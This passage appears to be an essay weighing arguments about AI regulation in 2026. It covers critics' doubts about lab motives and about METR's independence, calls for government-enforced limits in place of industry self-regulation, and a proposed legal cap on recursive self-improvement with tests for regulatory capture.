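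A person's motive for making an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is right. If a fire-extinguisher salesman says that a building has dangerous wiring, his commission is a good reason to send for an electrician but no evidence that the wiring is safe. Motive matters most when people have to take the speaker's word. Sacks admits that he can't see what the companies see in their laboratories, and neither can nearly anyone else. He also doubts that METR is independent. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. This doesn't prove that METR's findings are wrong, but a regulator should want somebody without such ties to confirm them.

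Sacks's own test of sincerity is whether the companies slow down without being forced to, and they partly passed it with their pauses and delays in 2026. But a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether it is right. The communication scholar Dave Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. He objects to leaving companies in charge of the limits, and a red line that governments enforced would partly meet that objection.

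According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, Amodei's latest proposal would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and let the government block a company's internal training as well as its releases. Those powers would bind Anthropic too. Hot Air expects the evaluators to be friends of Anthropic. Lawmakers could prevent that by excluding anyone funded by a developer or its major investors. After a few years, outsiders could check which companies' models the regulator had blocked, whether the leading companies had gained more market share than in countries without the rule, and whether the companies that had asked for a line began lobbying to move it once their own models came close to it.
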